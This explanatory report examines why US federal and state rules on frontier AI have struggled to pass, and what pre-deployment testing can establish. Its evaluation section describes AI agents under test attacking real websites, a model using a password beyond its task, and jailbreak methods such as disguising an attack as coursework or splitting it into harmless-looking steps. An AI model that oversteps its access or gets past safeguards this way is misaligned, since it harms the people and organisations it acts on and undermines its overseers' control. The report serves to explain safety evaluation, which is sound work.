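# Why AI regulation has struggled to pass, and whether testing AI systems before release can make rules effective

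## What is being regulated, and what is a test before release?

AI regulation is the body of law that governs how people build, sell and use AI systems. Some of it covers particular uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. A newer and more disputed part covers the most capable general-purpose models, whatever buyers use them for. Legislators in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and elsewhere have worked on rules for these models since the early 2020s.

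In this report, AI regulation has "struggled" where bills died, and also where legislators weakened laws before the final vote or postponed them after it. Some laws on AI models are in force, for instance in California and the European Union.

This report examines why rules for the most capable AI models have been so hard to pass and keep intact, and whether tests before release can establish enough about a model for a law to rest on them. The proposed explanations for the difficulty are the many stages at which a bill can be stopped, the organisation and money of its opponents, and an honest worry about acting too soon. On that last point, the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts too early may entrench a measure that does not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.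 Tests that work before release would shorten that wait, so the worry about timing depends partly on how good the tests are.

### Frontier models

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a developer adjusts during training. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. That definition would be hard for a court to apply, so legislators in California and Brussels turned to the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which can be counted.

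California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, does this most plainly. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. The act defines a "foundation model" as a model with broad training data and a general design that people can adapt to many tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications). Ten thousand processors, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would need nearly four months of continuous work to reach that total.

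The European Union set its threshold at a tenth of that. Under the AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Commission can also place a model in that class by its own decision, based on other criteria.

The amount of computation used in training measures effort and is only an indirect sign of danger. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A computation threshold does well on both points, but it becomes less reliable over time because better algorithms can produce the same ability with a smaller training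 run. Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements among the reasons for the Commission to change the threshold. A threshold of this kind can pick out the models that deserve scrutiny, but someone has to examine what a model does to find out whether it is dangerous.

SB 53 also defines "catastrophic risk". In AGORA's copy, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Biased hiring decisions, which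 most people would also call an AI risk, fall under other laws.

### Developers and deployers

A developer makes a model or a system, and a deployer uses it in its own work. The AI Act calls a developer a "provider" when it puts its product on the market under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

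The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is built around this split. It covers automated technology that materially influences decisions in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. The developer must give the deployer documentation of the technology's purpose, its known limitations and the categories of data used to train it. The deployer, say a bank, must notify the applicant that it uses such technology, describe the technology's role within thirty days of a refusal, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. The division makes sense because the bank knows the applicant but relies on the developer for knowledge of the product.

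Real supply chains are longer. Suppose an AI company trains a general-purpose model, a software firm builds a recruitment tool on it, and an employer buys the tool. Colorado's law places duties on the software firm and the employer, but it may not cover the AI company at all if that company never marketed its model for decisions such as hiring. SB 53 instead places duties on the company that trained the model. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

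Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party. Giving the model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count, so outside testers can examine it before it is deployed. The company's own staff may already be using the model for their work before release. SB 53 separately requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

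### Statutes, orders, rules and promises

A government can regulate AI through several instruments, some of which last much longer than others. The main ones in the United States compare as follows.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature, usually with the signature of a president or governor | Everyone within its terms, companies included | The legislature, by a new statute; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional; Congress, if it is a state statute |
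| Executive order | A president or governor | Mainly the officials and agencies under that person | The same president or governor, or a successor; a court; in many cases the legislature |
| Agency rule | An agency, under a power that a statute gives it | The companies and people whom the statute covers | The agency, by making a new rule; the legislature; a court |
| Voluntary commitment | A company, alone or with others | That company, by its word | The company |

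Executive orders mostly affect companies indirectly. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide for members of Congress, explains that an order has legal effect only if the president draws on a power from the Constitution or from Congress, and that a later president can generally revoke it. In December 2025, President Trump issued an order on a national policy framework for AI. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI regulations, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), but it does not itself repeal any state law. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) argues that doing so would require a compromise between the two parties in Congress.

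An agency rule fills in a statute. Colorado's attorney general, for example, must adopt rules by 1 January 2027 on what a deployer has to disclose to an applicant after a refusal. Rules are slower to undo than orders, because an agency that wants to drop one normally has to go through the rule-making procedure again. How much a legislature hands over varies. The European Commission can change the 10^25 line itself, through what EU law calls a delegated act. In California the Department of Technology only recommends, and the Legislature must adopt any change, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out. (The AI Act is formally a "Regulation", but in EU usage that is a statute, one that applies directly in every member state.)

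Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management was still voluntary. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. California legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published such frameworks by choice, then required large developers to write, publish and comply with one. Each company still decides most of what its framework contains, and it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

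A veto point is a stage in lawmaking at which a person or body can stop a proposal. A bill in the US Congress needs approval from committees, both chambers and the president, and a refusal by any of them usually ends it.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Congress can preempt state law expressly or by implication, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023). It can also write a savings clause to protect chosen state laws. Under "floor preemption," federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. In March 2026, President Trump asked Congress for a framework that would override state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026).

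### A simulated attack

A pre-deployment evaluation is a structured test of a model before its release. For example, a developer that has finished training a model may need to know whether criminals could use it to break into a company's computers. All figures below are invented.

The developer's engineers build a copy of an office network with forty machines, a few ordinary security mistakes, and a file of fake customer records on a server deep inside. They seal it off from the internet, a precaution that matters because in 2026 AI agents being tested for hacking ability attacked real business and government websites, as reported in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. The engineers then connect the model to software that lets it type commands and read the results, give it control of one employee's laptop, and tell it to fetch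 the file. To succeed, it must find the other machines, get a password, gain administrator rights, reach the server, and copy the records.

Chance affects what a model does, so they run the exercise twenty times. The model gets the file in seven runs, or 35 percent. Months earlier, the company had set a threshold, a level of capability at which its policy requires action. If a model completes the whole attack without human help in at least a quarter of the runs, the company will not release it without stronger protections. This model exceeds the threshold, so the company can hold it back, offer it to a few vetted customers, or add protections and test those.

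The 25 percent figure came from someone's judgment about how a mock office compares with a real bank and how much risk is acceptable, not from the test itself. Under SB 53, the developer makes that judgment and must describe in its framework how it defines and assesses its thresholds, how it applies mitigations, and how it reviews both before deciding to deploy.

The twenty runs measured capability, meaning what a model can do, so the engineers need to draw out its best performance, which the field calls elicitation. They supply good tools, allow enough time, and disable any training or filter that would make the model refuse. Without elicitation, a score of zero is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or may have it but not have shown it.

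The engineers can use the same network for a propensity evaluation, which tests what the model tends to do without being told to. They ask the model to do a routine repair on the failed backup system. A password for the payroll server lies in an open folder, and using it would save the model an hour, but nobody mentions it. They then count the runs in which the model enters the payroll server anyway. The test is meant to show the model's ordinary behavior, so elicitation would spoil it, and the result is less informative if the model can tell that the office is fake.

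For a safeguard evaluation, testers switch the protections back on. The model is trained to refuse criminal requests, and a second program screens what users type. The testers act as criminals trying to get past both, either by disguising the attack as coursework or by splitting it into steps that each look harmless. They record how often they succeed and how many hours it takes.

If the model can carry out the attack but its safeguards hold, the company has a case that the risk of criminal misuse shouldn't block release. Those safeguards may do little to stop the model from entering the payroll server on its own, because there would be no criminal request for them to catch. If the model could not finish the attack even when testers tried hard to make it do so, weak safeguards against that misuse matter less. A statute that required only "testing" would let a developer run only the evaluations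 it expected to pass.

### Tests, audits and approvals

All of these evaluations are tests of what the model does, whereas an audit checks whether the developer's claims are true. Suppose the company publishes its score of seven in twenty. An auditor would want to see the logs of all the runs, in case there were thirty and the company left out ten. The auditor would also check whether the refusals were really off, whether the company set its threshold before it saw the score, and whether the model on sale is the same version that was tested. An auditor could settle most of this from records and interviews, perhaps without using the model at all.

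Evaluating and auditing AI systems are different jobs, though one person can do both, and everyday usage blurs them. Jefferson Public Radio, for example, describes AI evaluators as people who audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them. The same article reports guidelines from Matt O'Shaughnessy, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, and his colleagues. They want audits to examine the technology and also the incentives inside AI companies, which a test on a simulated network would not reveal.

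An approval decides whether the developer may release the model, and it requires someone with the authority to refuse. With medicines, for example, the manufacturer runs the trials, inspectors check its records, and a regulator grants or withholds the licence. The AI Act provides for something similar, a "conformity assessment", for "high-risk" AI systems, which are a separate class from general-purpose models. According to the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the assessment demonstrates whether a system meets the requirements, and the outside bodies that carry out such assessments may test, inspect and certify.

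SB 53 does not require large developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. Before or when it deploys a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If the developer breaks the law, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the model may already be in use by then.

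## Why has Congress passed no comprehensive AI law?

By early December 2026, Congress had made it a crime to publish fake intimate images made with AI, but it had passed no law on how companies build and release frontier models. It also had not passed the law the White House wanted, which would have overridden the states' AI rules. An explanation has to cover both failures, since neither the supporters of strict rules nor the supporters of few rules got the law they wanted.

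George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) sets out a theory that can help explain why Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. In this theory, a veto player is a person or body that must agree before the law can change. The more veto players a country has, and the further apart their views, the harder it is to change the law. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) applies similar reasoning to Congress and works out which member's vote decides whether a bill survives.

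### Where a bill can die

An ordinary bill has to get past these stages:

1. A member introduces the bill, and the leadership of the chamber refers it to one or more committees. Each extra committee is another group that can hold it up.
2. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing and then a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on it. If the chair does nothing, the bill stays where it is.
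3. The majority's leaders decide whether the full chamber will debate the bill, and when.
4. The chamber votes. In the Senate a minority can keep a debate going indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster, and on most bills it takes 60 of the 100 senators to end it.
5. The other chamber goes through the same steps, and both must then agree on a single text.
6. The president signs the bill or vetoes it. Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of the votes in each house.

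A bill also has to pass both chambers within a single two-year Congress. If it doesn't, it expires and its sponsors have to start again. The 119th Congress, which began in January 2025, ends on 3 January 2027.

A bill can die at most of these stages without anyone voting against it. In a poster at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, Khan, Rushdi and Akengin tried to measure how often that happens. They sorted 150 AI bills introduced in Congress between 2017 and August 2025 by where they stopped. They classified 89 as stalled in committee. Another 26 had no action after introduction, 14 expired, and 13 were on a calendar awaiting a floor vote. Three passed, none of them on AI safety, and Congress rejected one.

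The general picture is believable, but the poster's statistics are not reliable. Its categories add up to 150 bills only if the four that passed or failed in a vote are counted twice. Those four bills make the "action rate" 2.7 percent, but the poster gives it as 4.23 percent and compares that with 6.25 percent for all bills. The poster also reports that bills with more sponsors are more likely to stall, with a p-value of 0.027. Its stated method includes a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of tests. With twelve predictors in the model, the cut-off falls to about 0.004, so the finding is not statistically significant. Some of the bills counted as "stalled" also had sixteen months left in the current Congress.

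On these numbers, AI bills pass about as rarely as bills in general. In the Congress of 2023 and 2024, members introduced roughly 16,000 bills and 274 became law, which is under 2 percent. Three of 150 AI bills passed, which is 2 percent. Neither count includes proposals that members folded into larger bills. The low pass rate is therefore poor evidence that AI faces special resistance. The question is why no bill on frontier models was among the few that passed.

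### The theory on a ten-point scale

Suppose every possible AI policy lies on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a company needs a licence to train a frontier model). All the numbers here are invented. Each player has an ideal point, x, and likes a policy less the further it is from x in either direction. The current policy is the status quo, q. A player accepts a new policy only if it is at least as close to x as q is. The acceptable policies therefore run from q to 2x − q, the point equally far from x on the other side.

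With few rules in place, q = 2. The House median, the member with half the House on either side, is at 6 and accepts anything from 2 to 10. The filibuster pivot, the senator whose vote brings the total to 60, is at 4 and accepts anything from 2 to 6. The president is at 2.5 and accepts only 2 to 3. All three must accept a bill, so only a policy between 2 and 3 can pass, though the House median prefers 6.

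Then several states pass AI laws of their own. Companies that operate nationally have to follow them, and q rises to 4.

| Player | Ideal point | Accepts when q = 2 | Accepts when q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House median | 6 | 2 to 10 | 4 to 8 |
| Filibuster pivot | 4 | 2 to 6 | 4 only |
| President | 2.5 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| All of them | | 2 to 3 | 4 only |

The president now wants to move policy down the scale, while the House wants to move it up. A stricter federal law fails because the president vetoes it, and a preemption law moving policy back towards 2 fails in the House. The same deadlock holds for any status quo between 2.5 and 6, which Krehbiel calls the gridlock interval.

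The filibuster makes no difference in this example. The pivotal senator's position is between the president's and the House median's, so that senator accepts any change that both of them accept. Abolishing the filibuster would therefore leave the last row of the table unchanged. Congress's power to override a veto could matter more. If the member whose vote completes the two-thirds majority is at 3 and q is at 2, that member accepts anything up to 4, so Congress could enact a law at 4 over the president's veto. Once state laws have moved q to 4, the same member refuses anything stricter.

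The model has only one scale, but a preemption bill involves at least two questions: how strict the rules are, and whether Congress or the states write them. This leaves room for a trade in which one side gets tougher federal duties and the other gets a single national rulebook. The sponsors of the main bills of 2026 were attempting that trade. The model also leaves out the committee chair's power to block a bill by never scheduling a hearing. And since nobody has measured positions on this scale for frontier AI, it is easy to pick numbers afterwards that fit whatever happened. A fairer way to use the model is to work out which bills would pass if it is right, and compare them with the record.

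### From the Senate forums to the moratorium vote

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of closed forums on AI with technology executives, researchers, and leaders of unions and civil-rights groups. In a 2024 report, the bipartisan working group he had formed recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards around it, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026), an Associated Press story. The report left it to congressional committees to write laws.

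Three pairs of senators, each with one Democrat and one Republican, proposed AI rules, but none of the proposals got a vote on the Senate floor. In September 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published an outline for an independent body that would license developers of advanced models. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar later wrote a bill under which companies would certify their own compliance with federal standards for the highest-impact AI systems. Maria Cantwell and Todd Young wrote another to write the government's new AI Safety Institute into law. Both bills cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024 and expired the following January.

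These bills had sponsors in both parties but failed before any president could veto them or any senator needed to filibuster them. This fits poorly with the theory, which focuses on the president and the sixtieth senator. A defender can reply that the threat of a veto or filibuster is enough, because leaders do not give floor time to a bill they expect to lose later. That is plausible, but the fact that leaders dropped a bill does not show whether they expected it to lose or did not care about it. There is some evidence of indifference in 2025 and 2026, when Republicans controlled both houses. WFTV reported that they concentrated on innovation and made no major push for safeguards.

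Congress did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed a version in December 2024 that the House let lapse, then passed it again in February 2025 without a recorded vote. The House followed by 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it that May. The theory correctly predicts this easy passage, because nearly everyone involved wanted more protection than existing law gave. The act also places its duties on the people who post such images and the platforms that host them, and almost none on companies that train general-purpose models.

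The same month, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that year's budget reconciliation bill. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take it out (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The filibuster cannot explain this defeat, because a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, which the moratorium lacked. The tally exaggerates the hostility to preemption, though. A compromise to shorten the ban to five years had collapsed the day before, and with the provision certain to fail, its chief advocate, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, also voted to remove it.

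Republican leaders next tried the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress passes one every year, so a provision attached to it can become law without a separate vote, and a member who dislikes the provision has to weigh it against the whole of defence policy. Democrats and a number of Republicans objected anyway, and in early December 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that the bill would not include preemption. The defence bill still attracts other AI measures. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), members of both parties were trying that month to add limits on AI chip exports to the next defence bill, with support from the Republican Speaker and the Democratic leader.

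### Preemption without a statute

After failing twice in Congress, the administration turned to its existing powers. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of their federal broadband money that does not pay for building networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes both provisions and the objections of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy and civil-liberties group. The center's director, Alan Butler, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

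The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, joined in on 1 July 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, the commission would take the position that federal law already preempts an act like Colorado's 2024 AI law by implication, wherever the two conflict. But implied preemption requires a federal rule for the state law to conflict with. Congress has passed none on AI models, so the commission has to rely on its general powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. EPIC replied that the commission cannot preempt state law at all. A court might have begun to settle the question in Colorado, where the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued, but the state replaced its act before any court ruled.

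A presidential order can affect the bargaining even if it repeals no law. If the threat of a lawsuit or a lost grant persuades a state legislature to wait, policy moves towards what the president wants without a vote in Congress. But when Congress doesn't act, states that are willing to legislate can set their own rules, which moves policy the other way. Each side therefore had some reason to think that delay might help it.

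In March 2026 the White House followed the order by asking Congress for an overriding framework that would set a "minimally burdensome national standard".

### The Great American AI Act

The most serious attempt at a bargain came on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. In return, for three years Congress would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still regulate how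 people use AI.

The draft came two days after the White House set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models by executive order, which made it somewhat easier politically for Republicans to support a safety law. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, the draft's sponsors, Obernolte and Trahan, argued that an AI law would outlast changes of government only if both parties wrote it, and that AI's risks cross state borders.

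Industry groups also argue that inconsistent state rules are costly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example that the group's head, Matt Schruers, gave at a panel. Some online-safety rules require a company to check users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect to do so. He added that inconsistent rules would be hardest on small firms, which might withdraw from some states. However, his example comes from child safety, which the 2026 federal bills mostly leave to the states, and it does not establish that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois impose conflicting requirements.

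Opponents focused on the state laws that the draft would override. Trahan's office acknowledged that it would preempt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content. The office said the three states' frontier safety laws would be "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned in Roll Call that the draft would turn today's minimum standards into a federal maximum. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), they predicted that technology companies would use the freeze in court to strike down state measures. The signers included Doug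 Fiefia, a Utah Republican, so the dispute did not follow party lines.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but still judged it worse than nothing as written because it displaced so much state law. This fits what the ten-point example predicts once q has risen, which is that a federal rule that would have been a clear gain when the states had no laws can be a loss after they have passed some.

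Trahan answered part of this criticism. Under the draft, state attorneys general could choose to receive developers' non-public reports and would share the power to enforce the federal rules. Her office compares the arrangement with the Clean Air Act and says it keeps the federal government from being a single point of failure (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). States could enforce the law if a federal administration declined to, but the arrangement would not let them add rules that Congress left out, which was the power the critics most wanted to keep.

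### Eight committees

The draft was also difficult to move through the House as one bill because it covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, teacher training and workforce programmes as well as safety. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors therefore split it by subject. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. By mid-September none had reached the House floor, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

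Splitting the package let the easier parts advance, but the contested parts, now in a separate bill, had to attract support without the research and training money that might have won them votes. Obernolte planned to rejoin the pieces for a floor vote in December.

The contested part became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the same six members introduced on 23 July. It would require developers that train models above the computation threshold in California's SB 53 to publish information about their models and report safety incidents. The larger of these developers would also need outside auditors or verifiers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes narrower preemption than the June draft's. States could not impose new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The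 summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. California's law on training data, which is not about catastrophic risk, would apparently survive. But the summary mentions no three-year limit, so the sponsors seem to have made the preemption permanent in exchange for narrowing it.

Even this slimmed-down bill fell under the jurisdiction of more than one committee. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred it to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee.

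On the same day in July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which is before the Homeland Security Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act would give a similar power to the Commerce Department and make it the only means by which any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so Congress could hardly pass both bills as they stand. Members who all wanted an emergency power had proposed giving it to different departments, through different committees.

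Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. Press coverage up to early December mentions neither that hearing nor a floor vote, and Broadband Breakfast still described the bill as introduced in the last week of November. Reporters could have missed a hearing, but a vote of the full House would probably have been reported. Other committees took up parts of the subject. A House Oversight subcommittee met on 2 December to discuss cyberattacks that use AI. White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* reported that members thought existing law might already provide suitable tools. The House Homeland Security Committee scheduled *Not If, But When*, a hearing on frontier AI and readiness for a major incident, for 10 December.

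### From a ceiling to a floor

The bargain between Obernolte and Trahan began to break down after the November election. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that switches to floor preemption, which would let more protective state laws stand. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The revision would also require disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) adds that federal officials could order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

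A federal floor answers the objection that Bullock and the state lawmakers had raised, but it also takes away most of what the other side was getting. A company that must meet the federal standard and a stricter one in California still has two sets of rules to follow, so a Republican who accepted new federal duties for the sake of uniformity has less reason to accept them now. A floor also creates a legal problem, because someone has to decide whether a state law is "more protective". If a state requires audits every two years but makes them much deeper than the federal yearly audit, lawyers could argue either side.

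Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, takes the same position on the main point. He has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling, and he is drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Democrats had been divided since the summer. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described some as seeking a compromise and others as wanting sweeping regulation.

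The election gave the second group a reason to wait. Rebecca Kern, a reporter who covers the subject for the Capitol Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that Democrats could push for stronger safeguards in 2027 instead of accepting concessions made in the current Congress. A member may reject a bill that improves on the status quo because a better one seems likely in a few months. The ten-point model doesn't account for this motive because it treats each vote as a single event.

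But the same Congress passed a large and disputed permitting bill in its last weeks. The bill passed the Senate by 62 to 33 and then, on 1 December, the House by 249 to 176. It runs to nearly 500 pages and amends several of the country's main environmental statutes. Some Democrats had urged colleagues to hold out for better terms in January, when their party would control both houses, yet 46 Democrats voted for it, according to HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026). Like an ordinary AI bill, it needed 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. One important difference was that Trump had promised to sign it. The number of stages therefore cannot by itself explain why the AI bills failed. A bill fails at a stage when someone with power over that stage prefers things as they are.

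### What the 2026 election changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues put the majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. The 56 include two independents who vote with the party, according to the Rio Times' *Who Will Chair Congress's Key Committees* (2026). The vote counts below apply from January and assume that every member votes and every Democrat agrees.

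| Hurdle | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| Ending a filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Supporters of a strict law could plausibly win the four Republican senators they need to overcome a filibuster. Hawley has introduced a bill to make AI developers and operators liable for harm, and the Associated Press quoted Cruz as hoping that the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because eleven Republican senators and thirty-one House Republicans would have to defy their own president. The veto has therefore become the main obstacle to a strict law, much as in the invented example, where the president's position, rather than the filibuster, limited what could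 pass.

The new Democratic House also makes a law that only preempts state AI rules less likely. Even a Republican Senate struck out the moratorium in 2025.

A single number oversimplifies Trump's position. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reported that he wrote in November that he was "100% in favor" of what he calls Super Intelligence, and WFTV reported that he has repeatedly insisted that little regulation is necessary. But Bullock saw a remarkable shift in the administration's statements and actions after April 2026, when the developer Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Voters may push in the same direction. In an NBC News exit poll, 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. If the president comes to prefer somewhat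 stricter rules than the country already has, the deadlock eases, but only for rules he is willing to accept.

Democrats also have to agree among themselves, and their proposals differ widely. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona has called for a pause in advanced AI development. Pramila Jayapal of Washington wants AI companies to hold federal charters and renew them every ten years. Trahan's revised bill is milder than either. A majority of 259 leaves room for some defections, but a bill that satisfies Ansari would lose the votes of the four Republican senators, and she might oppose one that satisfies the president.

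John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, has proposed to simplify the process with a select committee on AI that would bring together work now spread across existing committees. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supported the idea. Senators who would give up power were less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden, who is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee, said he would want to see the specifics, and Bernie Sanders, likely to chair the committee on health and labour, did not endorse it. Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, said that taking the issue away from his committee and others made no sense. In the House, Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel to protect their jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, had declined in October to rule one out.

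Whether such a panel would help depends on its powers. Most select committees in Congress can investigate and recommend but cannot send a bill to the floor. A committee of that type would produce a report, as Schumer's working group did in 2024, and the existing committees would still decide what to do with it. A panel that could write and approve bills would remove several veto points, which is also why the chairs of the existing committees have the most reason to resist it. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader over Van Hollen on 1 December, and Schumer had not said whether he wanted a select committee.

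Fiefia, Butler and Schruers disagree about nearly everything else in the preemption fight, but at Keith's panel that same day all three were doubtful about a comprehensive AI law. Fiefia said he was not confident that Congress could pass one within twelve months, and Butler did not expect one either. Schruers thought there would be some movement but doubted that it would amount to a comprehensive law.

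## What have states and other countries passed, and what was lost on the way?

While Congress argued over drafts, three states enacted laws on frontier models: California in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The California and New York laws are much weaker than the bills their sponsors began with. Illinois's law requires outside audits, which the other two states had considered and dropped.

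Such laws are a small part of what states do about AI. MultiState (2025) tracked 1,102 state AI bills that year. Of these, 320 dealt with deepfakes and 33 were broad consumer-protection bills similar to an act that Colorado passed in 2024. Only a dozen, in nine states, were "AI safety" bills of the kind that apply to frontier developers. That is about 1 percent of the total, which opponents of state regulation often cite as a burden on AI companies.

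### California tries twice

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The state Senate passed it by 32 to 1 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, 2024). Opposition grew over the summer, and in August Wiener softened the bill, partly by limiting what the attorney general could do before any harm occurred. The Assembly passed it on 28 August. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it a month later. He objected, among other things, that it singled out models by size and cost and ignored how people used them.

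Overriding a veto in California takes a two-thirds vote in each house. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 Assembly votes for the bill, six short of the 54 needed, and legislators did not attempt an override. The Legislature has not overridden a governor in more than four decades, so a veto is final in practice.

Newsom then commissioned Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to lead a report on how to regulate frontier models. It came out in June 2025, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, around its recommendations on transparency and incident reporting. The final version passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Newsom signed it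 exactly a year after his veto.

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the vetoed bill. The bill's main provisions compare with those of SB 53 as follows.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (enacted) |
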